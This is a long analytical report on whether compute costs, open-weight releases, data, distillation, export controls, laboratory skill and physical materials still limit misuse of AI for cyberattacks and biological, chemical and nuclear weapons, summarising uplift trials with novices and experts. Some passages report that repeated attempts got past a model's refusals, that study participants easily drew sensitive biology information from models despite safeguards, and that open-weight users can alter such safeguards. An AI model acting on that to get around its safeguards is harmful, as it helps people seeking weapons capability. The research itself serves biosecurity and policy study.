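Much of the new hardware goes into a few very large sites. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had projected would reach 1.1 million in July. An earlier record holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

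The leading AI companies' share of the world's computing power has been growing, so outsiders are not catching up even as the total number of chips rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Criminal groups, and even most governments, could not afford to train a frontier model, whatever the law allowed.

### Running a model on ordinary hardware

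The cost of running AI models has fallen as quickly as the cost of training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Competition and cheaper chips caused part of the drop, and better algorithms account for about threefold a year.

The cost can depend even more on the model than on the year. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models on a simulated attack against a company network, allowing each up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With two Chinese open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though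 DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far through the network.

Small models are gaining capabilities that used to require much larger ones. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the number of parameters needed to average 35 per cent on six benchmarks fell about tenfold within a year. A score of 35 per cent is a modest standard, since the best model on his list averaged 52 per cent, and developers may have tuned some models to the tests. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar pattern at a higher level of performance, with models that fit on a consumer graphics card in 2025 matching what the best models could do a year or less before.

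Puri then estimated how much computing power several harmful campaigns would take, each based on a real case, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Most of his estimates fell within the capacity of a single high-end Apple chip or an older Nvidia data-centre chip, neither of which was under US export controls. Ten of the Nvidia chips, which cost thousands of dollars in total second-hand, would exceed his highest estimate. He assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would be good enough, which he admits has not been fully proved. The simulation is strong evidence that compute would not stop these campaigns, but it cannot show how many people they would fool.

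Compute still limits how much a person can do with a model. A model often does better when it works on a problem longer, and somebody with one graphics card cannot run a thousand copies for a month. Barnett notes that if a dangerous result takes a very large amount of running time, only owners of large clusters may be able to reach it.

### What the release of weights changes

Most people who have a capable model on their own computer did not pay to train it. A company trained it and published its parameters, or weights. Pilz and colleagues treat this as a way around the investment barrier. Under the sorting test, a person freed from every law would still have lacked thousands of chips and a team of engineers before the release. After the release, the same person needs only the hardware to run the model and about a terabyte of storage, the size Barnett gives for the leading open models. The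 price of compute has not changed, but the cost of training no longer keeps anyone from having that model.

The remaining limits are mostly rules, because trained refusals do little once people have the weights. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. Barnett says nobody knows how to verify that all copies of a model are gone, even when the developer wants to delete it.

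In the worked example, an outsider waited about two years for the cost of training a capability to fall to $1 million. With open weights, the outsider waits a few months and pays nothing for training. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores.

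Open models appear to lag a little further behind in hacking ability. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models improve suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar gains on the same schedule. CAISI, the US counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable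 than the strongest closed American models.

The lag is short because a small number of well-funded companies choose to publish their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese labs do so, and that other developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Companies also change their policies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in 2024 calling open models the way forward, but by 2026 the company was moving towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success. If every large developer stopped publishing weights, existing copies would remain in circulation, but outsiders could not get anything better until training became cheaper. The speed of diffusion therefore depends on company policy as well as the price of chips.

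### When data are the scarce input

Training also requires data. In 2023 Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers could use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. Developers have since turned to heavily processed text and to synthetic data generated by other models. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent fall in training costs came from better data rather than better algorithms. But good data can be expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

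Data matter most as a barrier in specialised fields where training takes little compute. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ computing operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. The scarce resource was the collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Controls on chips would therefore do little to keep the most dangerous biological models out of general use, but controls on data might work.

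Some biosecurity researchers have proposed such controls for a small share of biological data, chiefly measurements that link a virus's genes to how it spreads or how much harm it does. Most data would stay open, and researchers would need approval to see the rest. A few developers already leave data out of training voluntarily. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

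How well a restriction on data works depends on whether the data exist and who already has them. If nobody has made the measurements, an outsider would need a laboratory and years of work to produce them, which is a resource barrier. If the data are in a public database, people already have copies, and a new rule would mainly inconvenience those who obey it. Restrictions therefore have the best chance of working on data that laboratories have not yet published. Even these slow honest research, including work on vaccines, so the case for them is strongest when they cover only a small class of data.

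### Distillation

A developer who lacks good training data can also get it from a stronger model. In distillation, the developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities and took about 3 per cent as much computing power to train.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. Small distilled models also perform considerably worse than the original. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the score on difficult science questions fell from 71.5 per cent to 62.1 for a model with 32 billion parameters, and to 33.8 for one with 1.5 billion. Reasoning models also need extensive trial-and-error training, which training on another model's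 answers cannot fully replace.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, takes surprisingly little data. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks.

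The Chinese officials have a point, because distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, but a company can enforce that contract only against accounts it detects. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate fits the second view better, because Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and a several-fold saving does not make up for that difference.

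A frontier company has one defence that does not depend on catching anyone. It can keep its strongest model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, so that outsiders cannot collect the model's answers.

### Whom do export controls reach?

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls and China's slower progress in making its own chips have together left a large gap in hardware, though it is hard to separate their effects. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

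The gap in capability is much smaller. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI. Luong credits the open approach, in which developers build on one another's published work, with keeping Chinese labs close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later, when Chinese factories may have caught up. Renting foreign computers through the cloud and smuggling also weaken the controls.

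Chip controls can therefore slow a rival state or a large company that wants to train or run AI on a large scale. They do very little to stop a small group that downloads a finished model, since the hardware in Puri's simulations was available to the public.

### Do compute thresholds still reach the people who matter?

Some laws impose stricter duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because in 2023 models trained with more compute were generally more capable.

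By Epoch AI's estimates, the European compute threshold covers the obsolete GPT-4 and misses much better models that anyone can download. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the threshold, and scores 126 on Epoch's Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold, and scores 146. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scores 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5. The estimates are uncertain, and some newer open models may be above the threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below it, so compute alone does not determine a model's legal status.

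The compute threshold still covers the most advanced models. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, fifty times the European threshold, and no developer is likely to match the most advanced models soon with a training run below that threshold. If the worst dangers appear first in the most expensive models, regulating a handful of large developers covers those dangers at the start. Pilz and colleagues argue this, but add that it holds only "for a time".

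A legislature could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. At Epoch AI's central rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁴ in two, so the law would need frequent revision. The lower threshold would soon cover many harmless projects. Puri measured the computing power used for some ordinary tasks, including spam detection, protein research and transcribing customers' calls, and each used more than any of his harmful campaigns. Specialised biological models are even harder to catch this way, since AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold.

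Barnett would keep thresholds but add much stronger controls. In the international regime he describes, governments would ban training runs above a limit, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. He considers it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control who runs it afterwards, because only training needs so many chips. But he writes that even under this regime, control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

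Someone who downloads a model does no training, so training thresholds don't apply to them. The law can instead require developers to test models before publishing the weights, but that requirement must also cover open models from developers in other countries to be effective. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk did not cover open models in August 2026.

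## Does AI give novices the laboratory skill that biological weapons require?

Anyone can now download an AI model that answers questions about laboratory work better than virologists typically do. Reflection released one in November 2026, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a score of 52 per cent on a test of practical virology where human experts scored 21 per cent. The cost of compute does little to keep such models from people who want them. If anything besides materials still stops a novice from making a biological weapon, it is probably the difficulty of the laboratory work itself.

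Laboratory skill is a resource barrier that AI could weaken without anyone noticing, so researchers have put novices into laboratories to find out.

### What 153 novices managed in eight weeks

The best evidence is still Active Site's trial from the summer of 2025, in which Hong and colleagues compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Apart from safety training, nobody taught them anything about the laboratory work, and they had to find out for themselves which materials they needed. Active Site has published the share of each group that succeeded at each task:

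| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without completed all three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of those with AI and 12 per cent of those without would do so. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help.

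The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The difference on the first core task came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at this task against 62.5 per cent of the others, a difference that was significant taken alone. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks, both with and without the people who had dropped out. With that many comparisons, one result that chance would produce one time in forty is not very surprising. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

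Other results also suggest that AI sped up the early work. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group. These 21 results are not independent, because a group that gets more people through the first step of a task will tend to be ahead at the later steps too.

Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools the five tasks, so that the result on each informs the estimates for the rest, and that allows for differences in participants' ability. The model estimates that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how little the main result showed, so it deserves somewhat less weight. Still, mid-2025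 AI models probably helped novices a little with laboratory work and very probably did not triple their chances of success.

The average success rates hide differences between novices that matter for security. Nobody could attempt the third core task without passing the first, so the third task's success rate already accounts for the first. If success at the second task had been unrelated to success at the third, about four of the 153 people would have completed all three, but nine did. People who left the study early probably explain part of the difference, but some novices also seem to have been good at this kind of work from the start. For them the barrier was much lower than the average suggests, and five of the nine completed all three tasks without AI.

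Participants with AI sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both they and the group without AI named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at the first core task, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

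### Where the advice went wrong

Some readers took Active Site's result as proof that the need for tacit knowledge protects us, while others said the 2025 models were not good enough. To find out which was right, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the second core task.

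That task began with choices that people could make entirely on a screen, where a language model should be most useful. Because of wrong choices at that stage, only 29 of the 60 participants who requested materials could have succeeded in the hands-on work. Twelve of those 29 did, or 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

The models' mistakes were partly to blame. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but that its requests were correct about as often. Participants got answers quickly but could not tell when they were wrong.

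Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models performed much worse on badly written questions. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift. Only 18 per cent of the AI group completed the third core task, so even if correcting these mistakes had got every participant through the second, at most 18 per cent could have completed all three, nearly three times the internet group's rate. The true figure would presumably be lower, though it could be higher if better models also helped with the third task.

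Rodriguez and colleagues show that the 2025 result did not measure hand skill alone. People who cite it as evidence that hands-on skill will remain a barrier as models improve are relying on failures that better models have partly removed. But the reanalysis does not show that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed. More than half of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed at the bench, and correct advice helps only if the novice asks for it and follows it.

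### Ten people at Los Alamos

The other public wet-lab study of novices is much smaller. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to complete a three-day procedure with harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five with OpenAI's o1 and the internet finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone.

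If AI made no difference, about a quarter of such trials would still show a gap at least this large in its favour. The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, for instance with writing a better prompt, so neither group relied only on what it could find on a screen. Most people in the internet group managed the procedure within two attempts, which left little room for AI to show an advantage.

The staff's observations are the more useful part of the pilot. An early version used a model that could talk and interpret video, but its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The later set-up, with o1, seemed to fix this, but some participants complained that reading o1's long, detailed answers slowed their work. Neither problem has much to do with manual skill, and a better product could fix both.

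### Large gains on the screen

Novices gain far more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave two groups of people with little background in biology difficult questions and design problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87.

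The novices with AI beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests that both groups had taken. This shows that novices can use AI to get answers that used to require a virologist. It does not show that they have a virologist's expertise, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

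The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Novices ignored good answers, asked the wrong questions or talked themselves out of the right choice. This suggests that on purely digital work the novice is becoming the weak part of the pair, and that a model which carries out the steps itself would do better than one that advises. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that "agentic scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and use other tools, can make a system more capable than the bare model that researchers usually test.

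The gain is about fourfold on a screen and perhaps 1.4-fold in the laboratory, partly because the two figures measure different things. Answering a question correctly is a much smaller achievement than finishing an experiment. Novices in the laboratory also have to work out what to ask, whereas a test gives them the question. They must notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it well enough for the model to diagnose.

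### Written plans, from novices and from biologists

In trials with human participants, developers mostly ask for written plans, which specialists then mark. The early results were reassuring. A 2024 RAND study, summarised by Gupta and colleagues, found no significant difference between plans made with and without models from the summer of 2023. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found slight gains that were also not significant.

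Gupta and colleagues have since run a far larger study of this kind at Amazon, with 527 participants across four types of weapon, including 139 in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Amazon's pre-release model gave them no material uplift. But the study counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared both when people planned with AI from the start and when they revised an existing plan with it. A moderate gain could easily fail that test. Specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 19 per cent of the biology cases they assessed, the lowest share of the four fields.

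People who already have training appear to gain more from AI than novices do. Anthropic has tested PhD-level biologists. In 2025, those who planned a virology procedure with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists scored 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% without it, though the assessors considered none of the plans fully viable. These trials used different models and marking schemes from Amazon's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but one would expect trained people to gain more because they can ask better questions and reject bad answers.

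In the most recent trial, Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 by giving 20 people with no science background five hours to write a plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives average scores of 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. That is reasonable for the typical participant, even without a control group, because the typical participant scored zero with AI and so cannot have gained anything measurable from it. But one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's combined marks. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, which is reasonable for comparing the two models but less so for estimating danger, because an attack needs only one capable person. With one such result among ten people, the true share of novices who would do this well could be well under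 1 per cent or more than 40 per cent.

Beam's low marks may also be partly due to its refusals. In a separate test, it declined 65 per cent of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 declined no more than 36 per cent. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the gap in marks, because Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the same virology test. If refusals caused the gap, the trial measured the effect of a built-in safeguard as well as the novices' lack of skill, and people who download an open-weight model can alter such safeguards.

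### Five years at Stepnogorsk

How long skill will remain a barrier depends on what the skill consists of, and researchers disagree about that. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues from the history of weapons programmes that AI changes much less than people fear. She notes that since the 1980s, commentators have claimed that one new technology after another would let amateurs make biological weapons.

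Her main evidence comes from the Soviet biological weapons program. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed anthrax and smallpox weapons for other sites to produce. The staff at those sites received samples and extensive written protocols, but they could not make the weapons until the designers came and worked beside them. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, producing the anthrax weapon took five years. After the visitors had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting the process to the site's equipment, people and conditions took another three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

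If state-backed professionals could not work from the designers' own documents, a novice with a chatbot's version of such documents seems to have little chance.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failures to where the knowledge was held. Individuals hold some of it, perhaps without knowing it, and pass it on by working next to someone for a long time. Some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in an organisation's habits. No one person has all of it, so she objects to analysts who treat tacit knowledge as a set of tips that an expert or a model could write down.

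She also objects that assessments of AI concentrate on designing an agent, which is only the first stage of making a weapon. The later stages need other kinds of expertise, which somebody has to combine. Even the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through development. Secrecy is a further handicap, because the precautions that hide a programme also stop its members from learning from one another. Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sometimes halted work or moved equipment because inspectors or police might come. In this report's terms, she describes a barrier of cooperation as well as one of skill, and a model that talks to one person at a time would do little to lower the cooperation barrier.

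### Weeks at the bench

Scientists at SecureBio reply that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together things that differ enormously in difficulty. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arrange them by how long they take to learn:

| Kind of skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
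| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the most advanced skills are a real barrier for novices, who would need years of practice and a mentor. They think the basic skills are not, because teaching material is plentiful and many procedures tolerate mistakes. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, and that some expert judgement is hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous result.

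The two sides agree that expert judgement is hard to acquire and that basic technique is easier, but they disagree about how much expert judgement an attacker would need. The Soviet factories were meant to produce a reliable weapon in quantity for a state. A small group might be satisfied with much less, which would make Stepnogorsk a poor guide to its chances, though the group might still fail for reasons similar to Stepnogorsk's.

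### What the trials say about each view

The trial results on manual skill support SecureBio's position. Participants did so badly at first on Active Site's warm-up task that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day so that people could move on. By the end of the study, about 80 per cent had met the original standard. The first core task provides stronger evidence. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because it depends on technique and visual judgement that beginners traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group completed it with no mentor and no AI. They seem to have learned from videos much of what researchers had thought could only be taught in person.

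But the same trial is also evidence against the view that weeks are enough. After eight weeks, fewer than one novice in five had completed either of the other core tasks, even though the tasks were simplified, the organisers supplied the laboratory and everything in it, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous piece of work. Most of the students in SecureBio's figures on degrees and competitions also have support, from teachers in working laboratories. The figures therefore show that many people can acquire basic skill when taught, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not deny.

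Her claim that novices cannot judge a model's advice holds up very well for 2025. Almost half of the people who requested materials for the second core task then used a wrong combination. But a novice's inability to spot errors matters much less when the model makes few of them. The transcripts suggest that the error rate has dropped on these particular choices, but it has not dropped everywhere. On *BenchBench-Cloning*, the benchmark of complete experimental designs, even GPT-6 Astra passed only 27 per cent of the time on full protocols.

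No trial has tested her larger claim about production and teams. The wet-lab studies gave individuals short or separate tasks, and RAND used teams but asked them only for plans. Nobody has measured whether AI helps a group of strangers keep a long project going or move a process from one site to another, and doing so safely would be hard. The only evidence comes from historical cases, which date from a time when people with the necessary knowledge had to travel to Kazakhstan to share it.

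That difference may matter more than either side allows. A good part of the expert judgement in SecureBio's table is knowledge that experts could put into words but rarely do. Jia and colleagues call this weak tacit knowledge, as opposed to somatic knowledge, which is physical skill. A model trained on a vast amount of scientific writing might supply much of the weak kind on request, and the virology scores suggest that it already can when someone poses the question clearly. If so, AI is most likely to reduce the need for the skills that take years to learn, and novices can learn in weeks the manual skills that it cannot give them. The trials have not confirmed this inference. However, diagnosing a new failure also requires seeing it, on a particular machine with particular materials, and novices in 2025 were bad at describing what they saw to the model.

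Skill was therefore still a substantial barrier for novices in 2025, but it consisted less of manual technique than many people had assumed and more of choosing correctly and noticing mistakes. Better models can plausibly help with both, so the barrier may well fall below its level in the 2025 trial.

### The trials nobody has published

Two kinds of evidence are missing. No published wet-lab trial has tested experienced people, and none has used the models of late 2026.

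The gap in evidence about experienced people is probably the more serious one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task from 5 to 10 per cent, and biology graduates' from 40 to 60 per cent. The novices' rate doubles while the graduates' rises by only half, but AI adds five successes per hundred novices and twenty per hundred graduates. Researchers who test only novices would miss the larger increase. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge the gaps between disciplines, which would increase the number of people who can do a given kind of work even if no novices became biologists.

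The few reports of real use are consistent with this. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that the company thought could support biological weapons. We can't infer much about how common such use is from five cases that one company noticed, and novices may be asking elsewhere or asking less effectively. Still, a programme of trials without trained people would exclude the only kind of user in these reports.

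In one demonstration with professional scientists, OpenAI worked with the start-up Red Queen Bio and had GPT-5 propose changes to a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. The procedure became 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model can improve real bench work, but there was no comparison group working without the model, so we don't know how much the scientists would have achieved on their own. GPT-5 is also no longer a recent model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 could carry out in simulation, using harmless organisms. That evaluation did not test whether the model could help a novice do physical laboratory work.

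Active Site intends to repeat its study and thinks it could extend it to people with other skill levels, such as PhD students. Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for models more capable than Beam. Until such results appear, any numerical estimate of the risk will be a guess. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out common danger thresholds for all developers by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They were able to produce an illustrative estimate for cyberattacks, but found the public evidence on biology too thin to support any figure.

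Companies still have to judge the risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Anthropic agrees with SecureBio that the lower part of the skill barrier is weak, and with both sides that the upper part still offers some protection.

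Anthropic has acted on the more worrying half of that judgement. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company now offers its strongest public model in two forms. Everyone can use the one with strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research have to apply for the other. For users of that model, a barrier Anthropic built now provides part of the protection that used to come from lack of skill alone.

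## Do physical materials still limit biological, chemical, nuclear and missile threats?

Active Site gave its novices a stocked laboratory because it wanted to measure skill alone. Anyone planning an attack would also have to find equipment and materials, which a chatbot can't supply. A person who got all the necessary knowledge from a model would still lack nearly everything else needed for a nuclear weapon but much less for a biological one, which helps explain why specialists worry about biology most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. Pandemics worried them more than chemical attacks.

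### Nuclear weapons need a factory first

A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is fissile, and concentrating that portion takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and another plant has to separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

These plants have accounted for most of the cost since the first American bombs. The Manhattan Project, which built them, spent about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. More than four-fifths went on the sites that produced fissile material, and about 4 per cent went on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

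In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how much protection the secrecy of bomb designs gave. It asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and its experts judged the result credible. The need for design knowledge was apparently a weak barrier even then, so an AI model that has mastered the physics removes little of the protection against nuclear weapons.

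International agreements help keep the material scarce. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency's inspectors compare each country's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Exporting countries coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which lists equipment that its members should sell only under certain conditions.

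If all these agreements lapsed, a small group would still have no enrichment plant or reactor, and no realistic way to build one. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry already has much more of what it needs to make a weapon. It is limited in large part by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a government can leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006.

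A thief who stole existing material wouldn't need the plants that produce it. Guards, locks, inventory accounting and border checks protect this material, but these built barriers need continued funding.

AI might shorten a national weapons programme by doing some of the engineering. The programme would still need specialised machinery and years of construction on sites that are hard to hide. Published uplift studies test how much AI helps people plan attacks, so they don't estimate how much time it would save a government.

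### Chemical weapons and a scarcity made by law

Making chemical weapons doesn't require a rare element or a giant factory. Industry makes and trades many substances that have ordinary uses but could also serve as precursors, the ingredients of a weapon. Control therefore depends on knowing who is buying which substances and why.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including a molecule newly designed by AI. The convention also lists particular chemicals and precursors. Companies that handle them above certain amounts must declare it, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit their plants. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. About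 forty governments also coordinate their export licences for precursors and equipment through the Australia Group, an informal body.

Most of this scarcity would disappear if the rules did, because industry already makes the ingredients in large quantities. So precursor controls are more like the cigarette tax than the lack of an enrichment plant. The chemistry would still be difficult and dangerous. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, a lot of money and a purpose-built factory, but the factory never produced as much as the cult had planned. The cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

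AI has made it trivial to list possible toxic molecules, but this is a minor part of making a chemical weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules and had tens of thousands of candidates within hours. These candidates are only predictions, and someone would still have to work out how to make the substance, obtain the ingredients and survive the process.

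### Why biology is different

Because organisms reproduce, a biological weapons programme can start from very little material, so it need not leave the trail of bulk purchases that a chemical one does. It also uses much the same equipment as hospitals, universities and drug companies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons, but no inspectorate enforces it. Many countries license the laboratories that keep dangerous organisms, which helps control existing samples.

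Synthetic DNA lets people obtain genetic material without a sample. A customer sends a company a sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls this step the bottleneck between the digital and the physical, because it turns a design on a screen into a molecule that a living cell can copy. Turning that DNA into a weapon would still be difficult, as the novices' trouble with much simpler laboratory tasks suggests.

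Price is no longer a barrier to buying a synthetic gene. In the price series that people in the field usually cite, published by the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson, a synthetic gene cost several dollars per base (the unit of DNA's code) around 2000 and roughly ten cents per base by the late 2010s. The price of a 1,000-base gene therefore fell from thousands of dollars to about $100. A further fall would help research laboratories that place thousands of orders, but it would make almost no difference to someone who wanted a single gene.

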